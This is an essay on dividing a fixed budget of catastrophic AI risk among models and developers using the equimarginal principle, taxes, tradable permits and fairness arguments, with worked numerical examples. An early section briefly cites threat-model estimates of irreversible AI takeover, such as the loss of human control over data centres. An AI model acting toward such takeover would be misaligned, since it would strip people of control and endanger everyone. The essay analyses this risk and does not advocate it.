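# The equimarginal principle applied to allocating catastrophic AI risk

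## What a catastrophic risk budget is

A catastrophic risk budget is a fixed total of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) that a society is willing to accept, and that it may divide among the models, products and companies that create the risk. For example, a society might accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years. As with a household budget, whatever goes to one use is unavailable for others, so the society has to choose which uses of AI should get a share of the risk.

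The equimarginal principle is an old economic rule for dividing other scarce resources so that the last unit yields the same benefit in every use. If one more unit of risk would yield more benefit in a medical research model than in a video generator, moving a unit from the video generator to the medical model raises the total benefit without changing the total risk. This argument holds only under certain conditions, and AI may well not meet some of them.

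### Catastrophe, uses and developers

A catastrophic risk budget requires a definition of catastrophe, and current proposals define it very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any twelve months. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Even that event is hard to date, because an AI takeover would probably come in many steps, according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's regulatory proposals, *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The markers might range from a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, early on, to a billion deaths much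 later. The early markers are vaguer and harder to agree on, but by the time of the late ones, governments may long since have lost the power to intervene.

The arithmetic of a budget works with any of these definitions, provided the same one applies to every use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Once the definition of a catastrophe fixes the severity, only the likelihoods need to be added up. But under the model bill's definition, a use that might kill a hundred people and a use that might kill a billion draw on the budget equally if they are equally probable. One remedy is to keep a separate budget for each level of harm. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar, with separate limits for levels of harm from catastrophe up to extinction.

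A *use* is anything that draws on the budget: a model, a capability, a deployment, or a developer's whole programme. A *developer* is an organisation that builds AI models. A developer's programme includes its models, so all the uses in a budget must be at the same level. Otherwise, the same risk is counted twice.

The budget also has to cover a stated period, and any risk taken during that period counts against the budget even if no catastrophe follows. Someone who survives a gamble may feel that it used none of the budget. If a society reasoned this way and took a new 1% risk every year, its chance of catastrophe over a century would be 63%, so the 1% budget would not limit its total risk.

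### Spending a risk tolerance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) applied this way of thinking to AI developers in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They start from a "risk tolerance", the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In principle, they want regulators to set the figure through democratically legitimate processes, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. When they wrote the paper, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. Company safety frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

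Once the tolerance is a number, Campos and colleagues propose to treat it as a budget that developers can divide among capabilities. A better coding model also makes AI-enabled cyberattacks more likely, so a company that wants one might assign a larger part of its budget to cyber misuse. The company then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions, each requiring a certain safeguard if the model reaches a certain capability. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have a specified level of security, chosen to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. For any tolerance and capability level, there is a minimum safeguard that keeps the risk within the tolerance.

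In practice, they add, few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so capabilities are the main thing a developer can vary. The division of the budget therefore matters a good deal. With plenty of effective safeguards, a company could build nearly everything it wanted and then bring the risk back down, but without them it has to choose what to build.

Campos and colleagues would have experts advise on how a developer splits its risk budget among capabilities, and would weigh how much good each capability is likely to do, the developer's strategy and the model's main purpose. They give no formula, and these considerations can easily conflict. A coding model may be a company's strategic priority because its rivals sell one, even if accepting the same risk elsewhere would do more good. The equimarginal principle would give a rule based on expected benefits, and would count a developer's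 priorities only as far as they track those benefits. Society's total budget also has to be divided among developers before any of them can divide its own share.

Several other proposals address closely related problems. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continually estimating the risk of an AI system, combines component budgets for data, hardware and models into a total budget, and unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes an overall cap that a market divides through tradable permits, but the cap applies to risk-weighted computing power rather than the probability of catastrophe. An older forum post, *Risk Contracts*, whose subtitle calls it a crackpot idea, proposes that people trade permits in global risk itself, as they do for carbon dioxide.

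The most closely related work is a companion paper by the economist already mentioned. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from research into stronger models. Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. This is the right kind of marginal reasoning, but it is applied to computing power within one company. Little published work, if any, applies the equimarginal principle to AI catastrophe by name, so anyone judging the idea has to draw on allocation theory, economic models of catastrophe, models of competing developers, laboratory experiments, and the record of industries that have divided other risks.

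### How risks add

Unlike amounts of money, probabilities of catastrophe can't simply be added together. Suppose three independent sources of risk each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of catastrophe is 27.1%, not 30%. Adding the three probabilities overcounts the cases where more than one source would cause a catastrophe. The second source raises the total only in the 90% of cases where the first does not cause a catastrophe, so it adds 9 points, and the third adds 8.1.

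This is awkward for a budget because the amount each use takes from it would depend on the order in which the uses are counted. Three identical developers doing the same thing would use up 10, 9 and 8.1 points respectively.

*Cumulative hazard* removes the problem. A hazard rate is the chance per month (or year) that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over time, and over independent sources, gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

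P = 1 − e^(−H), or equivalently H = −ln(1 − P).

In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A 10% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Three sources with that risk add up to 0.316, which converts back to exactly 27.1%, and each uses the same amount of the budget regardless of the order in which they are counted.

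A convenient *unit of risk* is 0.001 of cumulative hazard, or about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. For small budgets, counting units is almost the same as counting tenths of a percentage point. For large ones the two drift apart:

| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard H | Units of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 105 |
| 27.1% | 0.316 | 316 |
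| 40% | 0.511 | 511 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 1,386 |

The last two rows are figures from the AI Futures Project. For the sake of example, it supposes a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if companies race at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Regulation might reduce that to around 40%, which the project calculates as an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. A 40% risk is 511 units, which three companies would use up in about 17 months at 10 units a month each. That is close to the year and a half that the full-speed race would take. The average treats the three companies alike and doesn't account for whether one would do more good with its 10 units than another.

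A monthly limit on hazard is also a poor substitute for a limit on total hazard. In the scenario in Gan's paper, a monthly cap and a deadline for development guarantee only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. The simulated risk is much lower, at 8% or less for the policy the paper examines most closely, because hazard is well below the cap for much of the period. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly.

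All this assumes that the sources of risk are independent. If three developers copy the same flawed safety method, their catastrophes tend to coincide, and three risks of 10% might total little more than 10%. If one developer's progress pushes the others to cut corners on safety, estimates made for each developer alone understate the total risk.

### Benefits and risks as curves

To divide a risk budget sensibly, we need to know how much extra benefit and extra risk would come from expanding each activity. Both change with the level of the activity, so it helps to think of them as curves.

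A *benefit curve* gives the benefit of a use at each level of activity. For example, on a 60-kilometre drive, going at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40 saves 30 minutes. Going at 80 instead of 60 saves another 15 minutes, and going at 100 instead of 80 saves another 9. The total time saved keeps rising, but each increase in speed adds less than the one before.

A *risk curve* gives the risk that a use creates at each level of activity. Crossing the same busy road every day carries about the same risk each time, so the curve is a straight line. The curve for an AI model left in service at constant capability would look similar if the AI added the same hazard every month, as it does in Gan's model when safety knowledge is held fixed.

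A risk curve is *convex* if each extra unit of activity adds at least as much risk as the one before. A straight line just meets this definition, because every unit adds the same risk. Driving speed meets it more clearly, because each further 20 kilometres an hour adds more danger than the last. Each increase in speed also saves less time than the last, so the minutes saved per unit of added risk fall at every step. The *marginal benefit per unit of risk*, which is the extra benefit from accepting one more small unit of risk, therefore starts high and declines steadily. The equimarginal principle works well in this case, because spreading the budget across uses avoids allocating risk where it would bring little extra benefit.

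Other risk curves are steep at first and then flatten. A new driver's first few months on the road add more danger than the same number of months later on. Similarly, once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, putting it on a second website adds little risk. With curves like these, it can be better to give one use a large share of the risk budget than to give several uses a small share each.

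A *threshold effect* is a jump in benefit or risk at some level of activity. For example, nearly all the benefit of building a bridge comes with the last span, and ice on a pond may hold five skaters but crack under a sixth. Threshold effects are features of the benefit and risk curves, unlike the "risk thresholds" that Koessler and colleagues discuss, which are limits that a regulator or a company chooses.

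### The size of the budget and its division

Setting the budget's size is a separate problem from dividing it, and most existing work is about the size. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in setting it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. Other industries already use numerical limits. For example, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

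For AI, proposed sizes for the budget vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the sake of faster growth. In its baseline, if AI raised growth to 30% a year, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of less than 0.28%, but would reject AI entirely if the risk continued and grew with consumption. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones instead estimates how much money reducing the risk is worth. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national output a year on reducing the risk.

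A limit of 0.28% is about 3 units of risk, and the AI Futures Project's 40% is 511. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one concerns extinction and the other takeover. The 40% is also an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and nobody calls that level desirable. Even so, the gap is very large, and no rule for dividing a budget can close it.

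The equimarginal principle applies once the total risk budget is set. Someone who would allow 3 units of risk and someone who would allow 511 may agree on how to allocate them, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. But the benefit of a slightly larger budget depends on how well society divides the current one, so a wasteful division can also mislead people about how large the budget should be.

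## The rule and the conditions it needs

The equimarginal principle began as advice on how to spend time. In an 1854 economic treatise, Hermann Heinrich Gossen considered a person who can choose among several pleasures but lacks the time to enjoy them all fully. He argued that to get the most pleasure overall, this person should enjoy each one only in part, and stop at the point where the strength of each "shall be the same for all pleasures", in the translation on HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*.

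Nobody took any notice, and shortly before his death in 1858 Gossen ordered all copies destroyed. One was found at the British Museum twenty years later, after other economists had reached similar ideas on their own. In 1895 Wilhelm Lexis named the passage Gossen's second law, as it is still known. The first law is that a pleasure weakens the longer it goes on without a break, and the second follows from it. If someone still enjoys the last minute of music more than the last minute of reading, they should read a little less and listen a little longer. As they do so, the last minute of music becomes less enjoyable and the last minute of reading more enjoyable, until the two are equal.

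Time is a good model for a risk budget because nobody can add hours to the day. *A Tale of Two Destinies* (Tubaro 2014) explains that Gossen saw limited time as the fundamental source of scarcity. When people allocate money instead, they have to account for prices, and the rule is to get the same satisfaction from the last coin spent on each good. In a risk budget, the hazard an activity adds takes the place of its price, so the rule compares activities by their extra benefit per unit of extra hazard.

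### Deriving the rule

Suppose a society has a budget of H units of risk and several uses for it. Use i receives h_i units and yields a benefit b_i(h_i), which is the most good it can do without creating more risk than that. A developer with a small share might release a weaker model or pay for stronger safeguards, and b_i assumes that it picks whichever sacrifices less. The society's problem is then to

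maximise b_1(h_1) + b_2(h_2) + … + b_n(h_n), subject to h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n = H, with no h_i below zero.

The marginal benefit per unit of risk in use i is b_i'(h_i). If it is 12 in one use and 7 in another, moving a small amount of risk ε from the second to the first gains 12ε and loses 7ε, so the total benefit rises by 5ε. The total risk stays the same, so the original split can't have been the best one. This works for any two uses with unequal marginal benefits, as long as the use with the lower marginal benefit has some risk to move. At the best split, then, every use that gets any risk has the same marginal benefit. A use that gets none may have a lower marginal benefit, because it has no risk to move elsewhere.

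The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same answer and also puts a number on the common value. It adds the constraint to the objective, with a multiplier λ (lambda):

L = Σ b_i(h_i) + λ(H − Σ h_i).

Setting the derivative with respect to each h_i to zero gives

b_i'(h_i) = λ for every use with h_i > 0, and b_i'(h_i) ≤ λ for every use with h_i = 0.

The multiplier λ is the *shadow price of risk*, the benefit the society would gain if its whole budget were one small unit larger.

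The argument so far shows only that the best split must satisfy the rule. A split that satisfies the rule must also be the best if every benefit curve is concave, meaning that each further unit of risk adds no more benefit than the one before. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so moving to any other split changes the benefit of use i by at most b_i'(h_i) times the change in its share, which is at most λ times that change. The changes in the shares add up to zero, so the total benefit can't rise.

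### A worked example

Take a budget of 10 units, or about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and three uses whose benefits we measure in points:

- Use A yields 20h − h², so its marginal benefit is 20 − 2h.
- Use B yields 12h − h²/2, so its marginal benefit is 12 − h.
- Use C yields 5h, so its marginal benefit is always 5.

If A and B share the whole budget, the rule requires 20 − 2h_A = 12 − h_B with h_A + h_B = 10. A therefore gets 6 units and B gets 4, and both marginal benefits are then 8. C would yield only 5 points per unit, so it gets nothing. The total benefit is 124 points, with 84 from A and 40 from B. An equal split between A and B would yield 122.5, and giving everything to A would yield only 100, because A's tenth unit adds almost nothing.

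The same answer comes from handing out whole units one at a time. Each successive unit is worth this much:

| Unit received | Use A | Use B | Use C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 17 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 3rd | 15 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 4th | 13 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 5th | 11 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 6th | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 7th | 7 | 5.5 | 5 |

The ten largest numbers are the first six in A's column and the first four in B's, and they add up to 124.

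Ranking uses by their average benefit would lead the society to misallocate risk. At the best split, A yields an average of 14 points per unit and B yields 10, but giving A a seventh unit would add only 7 points, and taking that unit from B would lose 8.5. A's average is high because of its early units, which it already has. A regulator who asks which model does the most good for its risk is comparing averages, which don't show where the next unit should go.

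The best proportions also change with the size of the budget. With 4 units or fewer, A gets everything. Above that, B gets a share too, and C gets one only when the budget exceeds 14.5 units, at which point λ has fallen to 5. So the society can't fix the split at 60% for A and 40% for B and apply it to every budget.

With 11 units, the total benefit would rise by 7.7 points to about 131.7. This gain is slightly less than the shadow price of 8 because the shadow price, λ, falls as the budget grows. It can fall to zero. Without C, for example, A and B could use at most 22 units between them, and any more would add no benefit. Gossen made the same point about goods in general, which have value only while people want more of them than there is.

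A shadow price is useful even when people disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, describes how this can work for climate change. Governments choose a target temperature, physicists turn it into a carbon budget, and economists set a carbon price that keeps emissions within the budget. Public bodies can then use that price in smaller decisions. Broome's example is Britain's National Health Service, which plans to reach net zero emissions by 2045 with money meant for health. A limit on total AI risk doesn't imply the same limit for every model, just as a net zero requirement for Britain doesn't imply one for every institution in it.

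A society can also use the shadow price to check its choice of budget. If it turns down one more unit of risk (a 0.1% chance of catastrophe) that would bring 8 points, it is treating a catastrophe as a loss of at least about 8,000 points, which is about 65 times what the three uses yield together. Anyone who thinks that figure is far too low has a reason to want a smaller budget.

### Why the budget should be in hazard

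The derivation adds up benefits as if they were certain, yet the whole point of the budget is that a catastrophe might wipe them out. Suppose it would destroy all of them. The expected benefit is then

e^(−H) × Σ b_i(h_i),

where e^(−H) is the chance of surviving. This factor depends only on the total hazard, so it is the same for every way of dividing the budget. With 10 units it is 0.990, which lowers the three totals in the example from 124, 122.5 and 100 to 122.8, 121.3 and 99.0. The ranking stands. It would also stand if a catastrophe left the benefits intact and caused some fixed loss instead, since the same expected loss would come off every total.

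People keep the benefits they enjoyed before a catastrophe, so a use that brings benefits early is worth somewhat more than the formula implies. The correction is tiny for a risk budget of 1%, but it might not be for one of 40%.

If we write each use's benefit as a function of its probability of catastrophe p_i, the rule takes a different form. Raising a probability from p_i by a small amount raises the hazard by that amount divided by (1 − p_i). The quantity to equalise is therefore

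b_i'(p_i)(1 − p_i).

If one developer has a 20% risk and another has a 2% risk, another percentage point adds about 12.5 units of hazard at the first and about 10.2 at the second. At the best split, the last percentage point must therefore yield about 22% more benefit at the riskier developer. For the shares in the worked example, 0.6% and 0.4%, the correction is only 0.2%, which a regulator could safely ignore.

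### The five conditions

The rule gives the best split if benefits are concave in risk, uses are divisible, risks are separable, someone knows the benefit curves, and it makes sense to add the benefits together.

The rule requires benefit to be a concave function of risk, as it is for driving speed. Thresholds and flattening risk curves can break this condition, and the split that equalizes marginal benefits may then be the worst one available.

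Divisibility means that a use can take a little more or a little less risk. Developers can make some adjustments, such as limiting who can use a model, what it may do, or how long it stays in service. But some decisions are all or nothing. Suppose B in the worked example needs exactly 7 units to go ahead. The society then does best by giving B 7 units and A the other 3, for a total benefit of 110.5. A's marginal benefit is 14 and B's is 5, so the society would normally move some risk from B to A, but B can't go ahead with less than 7. The rule no longer identifies the best split, and the society has to compare the possible combinations directly.

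Risks are separable if the hazard from one use doesn't depend on what the others do, so a race between developers would break this condition. *CENTRY* explicitly allows for such failures by requiring that any risk beyond the sum of the component risks also fit within the budget. Benefits must also be separable. A second model for designing antibiotics may be worth little once the first one works, so its benefit curve depends on how much of the risk budget went to the first.

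Mistakes about the benefit curves do fairly little harm, at least in this example. Suppose the regulator overestimates B's benefit as 15h − h²/2. It then gives A and B 5 units each, and the society gets 122.5 points instead of 124. A 25% error in B's starting marginal benefit lowers the total by only about 1%, because the marginal benefits are almost equal near the best split, so moving some risk between A and B changes the total little. Mistakes about risk are worse. If B is twice as hazardous as the regulator thinks, its 4 units are really 8, and the society is running 14 units of risk instead of 10 without knowing it. So measuring the risks well seems more important than refining the estimates of benefit.

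The last condition, that benefits can be summed, is partly a matter of ethics. Willingness to pay is a convenient measure of benefits, but rich people will pay more for the same thing. As Broome points out, an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The US Environmental Protection Agency's latest estimate of the social cost of carbon leaves this out, so one Swiss life counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives.

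The agency defends its method with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. In Broome's counterexample, a poor man, Lazarus, lives in a hovel that slightly spoils the view from a rich man's castle. The rich man, Dives, would pay enough to make Lazarus happy to move somewhere worse. If Dives has Lazarus moved and pays nothing, the move still counts as an improvement under the criterion, though Dives gains very little and Lazarus loses a lot. Broome would instead multiply each person's willingness to pay by a weight that reflects what money is worth to them, set so that a year of healthy life counts roughly the same for everyone. In an AI risk budget, such weights could shift risk from products for rich customers to work such as malaria research.

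### Reaching the same split with a tax or permits

A regulator can use a tax to produce the best split without working out the shares itself. Suppose it charges developers the monetary equivalent of 8 points for each unit of risk. A's developer expands until its marginal benefit falls to 8, which happens at 6 units. B's developer stops at 4, and C's developer stays out because it would pay 8 to gain 5. Each developer needs to know only its own curve.

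The regulator could also issue ten permits, each for one unit of risk, and let developers trade them. At any price below 8, the developers would want more than ten permits in total, and at any price above 8 they would want fewer. Competition therefore brings the price to 8, and the permits are split 6 and 4.

Economists worked out both methods for pollution, where the aim is to meet a fixed standard at the lowest cost. *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of early pollution pricing, credits William Baumol and Wallace Oates (1971) with the result for taxes and David Montgomery (1972) with the result for permits. Montgomery's paper, *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, starts from Kenneth Arrow's pessimistic conclusion that one could in theory create a market for the harm each polluter does to each victim, but every such market would have only one buyer and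 one seller, so competition could not keep the price in check. Permits that all polluters need can be traded in a competitive market.

Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate Montgomery's results. In a competitive market, permit prices satisfy the same conditions as the shadow prices in the cost-minimisation problem. Officials don't need to know what it costs firms to cut pollution. The final outcome is the same whoever receives the permits at the start.

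These results depend on what a permit allows. The damage from a tonne of smoke varies with where it blows, so Montgomery's permits covered the concentration of pollution at particular places, and a firm needed permits for every place its smoke reached. Krupnick and colleagues worried that buying in so many markets would be expensive. But if permits cover emissions instead and trade one for one, the system generally doesn't reach the cheapest solution, because firms whose smoke does different amounts of harm pay the same price per tonne.

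The harm from smoke depends on where it is released, but human extinction would reach everyone wherever it started, so a single market in hazard would be enough. Separate budgets for different levels of harm would require more than one market, because a developer would need permits under each. Permits for computing power would be like permits for smoke, because the same amount of computing can be much more dangerous in one project than in another.

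Taxes and permits differ when the regulator misjudges λ. If it sets the tax at 7 instead of 8, A takes 6.5 units and B takes 5, for a total of 11.5. With ten permits, the total stays at ten and only the price changes. A society that wants its limit on catastrophic risk to hold should probably prefer permits. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include systemic risk from frontier development among the harms a tax might address, and list measurement and leakage among the difficulties. If a tax drives a dangerous project abroad, the project still threatens people at home.

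Both methods also rely on developers' profits matching the good they do. If A were a medical research model whose developer earned only half of the benefit it creates, the developer would bid half as much for each permit. A would end up with 4 permits and B with 6, at a price of 6, and the total benefit would be 118 instead of 124. A subsidy for A could fix this, but the regulator would have to know A's benefits to set it, and the main attraction of the market was that the regulator didn't need to know them. There may also be only a few leading developers, and one could buy up permits just to keep its rivals out.

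### Who gains and who bears the risk

The derivation does not depend on who gets the benefits or who faces the danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is a serious flaw in risk analysis generally. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic advantages to Sweden as a whole may outweigh the total harm to health, even though the neighbours bear all of the harm and get only a small part of the gain. If we compare only the totals, a large enough benefit to some people can justify any risk to others.

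In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The factory can send a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 residents a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. But it may be unfair to him, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that a rational person could refuse to send him. He proposes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving might qualify, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains.

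For AI, how strong the objection is depends on the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person faces the same chance of death however the society divides the budget. The division affects only who gains, and whether anyone may impose the risk at all is a question about the budget's size. Smaller catastrophes are more like Hansson's factory. A model that helps attackers disable power grids mostly endangers people who depend on those grids, and those people may not use the model. Moving a unit of risk from one use to another can then move the danger from one group to another.

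One reply to the objection is to hand out the permits fairly and then let people trade them, which separates fairness from efficiency. Montgomery's result implies that the starting allocation doesn't affect where the risk ends up. In the worked example, every citizen could receive an equal fraction of the ten permits and sell it to the developers. A and B would still get 6 and 4 units. The citizens would collect 80 of the 124 points, and the developers and their customers would keep 44. In *Carbon trading*, Caney and Hepburn (2011) took up a related debate and considered objections to carbon markets based on ethics, justice and effectiveness. They concluded that only the objections about distributive justice hold up, and that these call for reforming the markets, not abolishing them.

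This answers the complaint about who gains, provided that everyone at risk gets permits. A scheme that gave them only to Americans would leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill. It is much less clear that it answers the complaint about who bears the risk. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, points out that no finite sum would compensate someone for being killed immediately, since the dead have no use for money. Economists had tried to avoid this problem by compensating people beforehand for the risk of death, which is much cheaper. Broome thinks that this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. If someone opens the box, the victims will refuse any offer and the project will be rejected, but while it stays shut they will accept a modest payment. People who sell their permits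 are in the same position, because they don't know whether they will be among the dead.

The argument applies most clearly when we know how many people will die but not who. With a 1% risk of extinction, most probably nobody will die, and if the worst happens, no unlucky minority will have died for everyone else's gain. So the charge that payment exploits ignorance about who will die is weaker here. But compensation after the event is impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The textbook chapter *Life and Death Choices* also notes that the usual tests for whether a change makes people better off assume a fixed population, and a catastrophe would change the population drastically.

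Consent doesn't solve this problem either. A citizen who sells a permit agrees to a risk that also falls on neighbours who would never sell. If a fifth of the citizens refused to sell at any price, the price would rise to about 9.3 and developers would have 8 units instead of 10, which would make everyone somewhat safer. But those who refused would still face most of the risk. The payments might also be far too small to make the risk worthwhile. At Charles Jones's valuation, a 1% risk of death would require payments and other benefits worth more than about $100,000 for each American. People in poor countries would sell for much less, which is the problem of Dives and Lazarus again.

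None of this shows that the equimarginal rule is wrong. Broome insists that a project which kills people may still be right on balance, but a compensation test can't establish that it is. His later paper treats goodness and fairness as separate considerations, because goodness calls for the largest possible total and fairness calls for equal treatment. On that view the rule covers only goodness, and a society has to decide how much of the total it would give up for fairness.

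The rule can at least help to calculate how much a fairness requirement lowers the total. Suppose that C is the only use that would help a group who gain nothing from A or B, and that the society reserves one unit for it on grounds of fairness. Dividing the other nine between A and B by the rule gives a total of 120.7 points, which is 3.3 fewer than without the reservation. Some people would gladly accept that loss and others would rather send the group money, but both can see the tradeoff.

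## Thresholds and non-convex risk curves

A split of the risk budget passes the equimarginal test if moving a little risk from one use to another would gain nothing. When risk curves have thresholds or flatten out, a split can pass even though a completely different one would yield twice the benefit.

### Equal margins at the worst split

Suppose two developers each run a service whose risk curve flattens, so that four times as much activity creates only twice as much risk. In suitable units, h units of risk then yield h² points of benefit. If society splits a risk budget of 10 units equally, both developers have the same marginal benefit, 2h = 10 points per unit, and the total benefit is 25 + 25 = 50 points. Giving all 10 units to one developer yields 100 points.

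The equal split is actually the worst way to use the whole budget. If one developer gets 5 + x units and the other gets 5 − x, the total is

(5 + x)² + (5 − x)² = 50 + 2x²,

which is lowest when x is zero. The first sliver of risk gains one developer as much as it costs the other. After that, the growing developer's marginal benefit rises and the shrinking developer's falls, so each further move gains more than the last.

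When two uses have equal marginal benefits, moving a small amount of risk ε from one to the other changes the total benefit by about ½(b_1'' + b_2'')ε², where b_i'' is the rate at which use i's marginal benefit changes as it gets more risk. If b_1'' + b_2'' is positive, moving risk in either direction raises the total, so the split can't be the best one. So at the best split, at most one of the uses that share the budget can have a rising marginal benefit.

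Charging for risk would end the equal split. At a price of 10 points per unit, a developer with 5 units has a marginal benefit equal to the price, but it pays 50 points for a benefit of 25. It would break even with either no risk or 10 units, so it wouldn't stay at 5. The price doesn't determine which developer should get the 10 units, so someone would have to choose.

### A use that needs six units

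Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose use A is a medical model that is useless until it reaches a certain capability, which takes 6 units of risk. A yields nothing below 6 units and 90 points once it reaches them. Use B has the curve from the earlier example, 12h − h²/2, and the budget is again 10 units.

If B gets everything, the society gets 70 points. This split passes the marginal test because B's marginal benefit has fallen to 2, but A's first unit would yield nothing. Moving one unit to A, or even five, would lower the total, but giving A 6 units and B 4 would yield 90 + 40 = 130 points.

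A price of 8 leads to the better split. B's developer stops at 4 units, as before. A's developer would pay 48 points for a benefit of 90, so it takes 6 units. It compares the whole project with no project, which the marginal test does not do. A's average benefit is 90/6, or 15 points per unit, so its developer goes ahead at any price below 15. Average benefits help decide whether a use like A should run at all, even though they were a poor guide to where the next unit should go in the smooth example.

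| Price per unit | Units for A | Units for B | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

As the price falls past 15, the total jumps from 0 to 6. No price produces a total in between.

### Totals that no price can reach

Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) analyses how far prices can guide allocation when benefit curves can have any shape. To allocate risk this way, the planner picks a price λ and gives each use the amount of risk that maximises its benefit minus λ times that amount. No other split of the resulting total risk can yield more total benefit.

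To prove this, suppose another split yielded more benefit with no more risk. Its total benefit minus λ times its risk would then be higher, so this difference would be higher for at least one use. That is impossible, because each use's original share already maximizes the difference for that use. The proof doesn't require the curves to be concave or even smooth. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but he did not promise that it would always find one.

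Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, point out that for many practical problems no multipliers give an allocation that uses exactly the available budget, though some may come close enough to be useful.

In the example with A and B, no price makes the developers' total use equal a budget of 5 units. The society does best by giving all 5 to B, for 47.5 points. B's marginal benefit is then 7, but at a price of 7 A's developer would also want 6 units. If the regulator issued five permits and let developers trade them, no price would clear the market, because A's developer would want more than five permits at any price below 15 and nobody would want any above 15.

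The shadow price is also misleading here. A sixth unit would let A run and raise the total from 47.5 to 90, but the shadow price at 5 units implies a gain of only about 7 points. A society that turns down the sixth unit is treating a catastrophe as a loss of at least about 42,500 points, not the 7,000 implied by the shadow price. Anyone who uses the shadow price to check the size of the budget should also look for thresholds just above it.

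Gaps are even more common when every project is all or nothing. This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose what to pack under a weight limit. Suppose the budget is 10 units and there are three projects:

- Project D needs 6 units and yields 90 points, or 15 per unit.
- Project E needs 5 units and yields 70 points, or 14 per unit.
- Project F needs 5 units and yields 65 points, or 13 per unit.

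A regulator who starts with the highest benefit per unit approves D, which yields 90 points and leaves 4 units that neither E nor F can use. Rejecting D and approving both E and F yields 135 points.

No price leads to this answer, because any price low enough for F is low enough for D too. Kaplan (1966), in *Solution of the Lorie-Savage and Similar Integer Programming Problems*, discussed Everett's method for similar yes-or-no choices in company investment and valued its simplicity. A later letter, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution to an Integer Programming Problem* (1968), pointed out that multipliers can find the best set of projects only if it is an extreme point, or corner, of a convex set. If we plot each combination of projects as a dot, by its total risk and total benefit, and stretch a string over the top of the dots, a price can pick out only the combinations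 that the string touches. At 10 units of risk, the string is at 146 points of benefit, which is what D plus four-fifths of E would yield. E and F together yield less, so they lie below the string.

### Drawing lots

When a project can't be partly carried out, a society can still choose to run all of it with a probability of, say, four-fifths. Brooks and Geoffrion interpret the problem their method solves this way, with the planner assigning a probability to each possible allocation and maximising expected benefit, subject to a limit on expected resource use. With one budget, the planner never needs to mix more than two allocations. Brooks and Geoffrion add that if such a lottery is legitimate and acceptable, the planner should have posed the problem that way in the first place.

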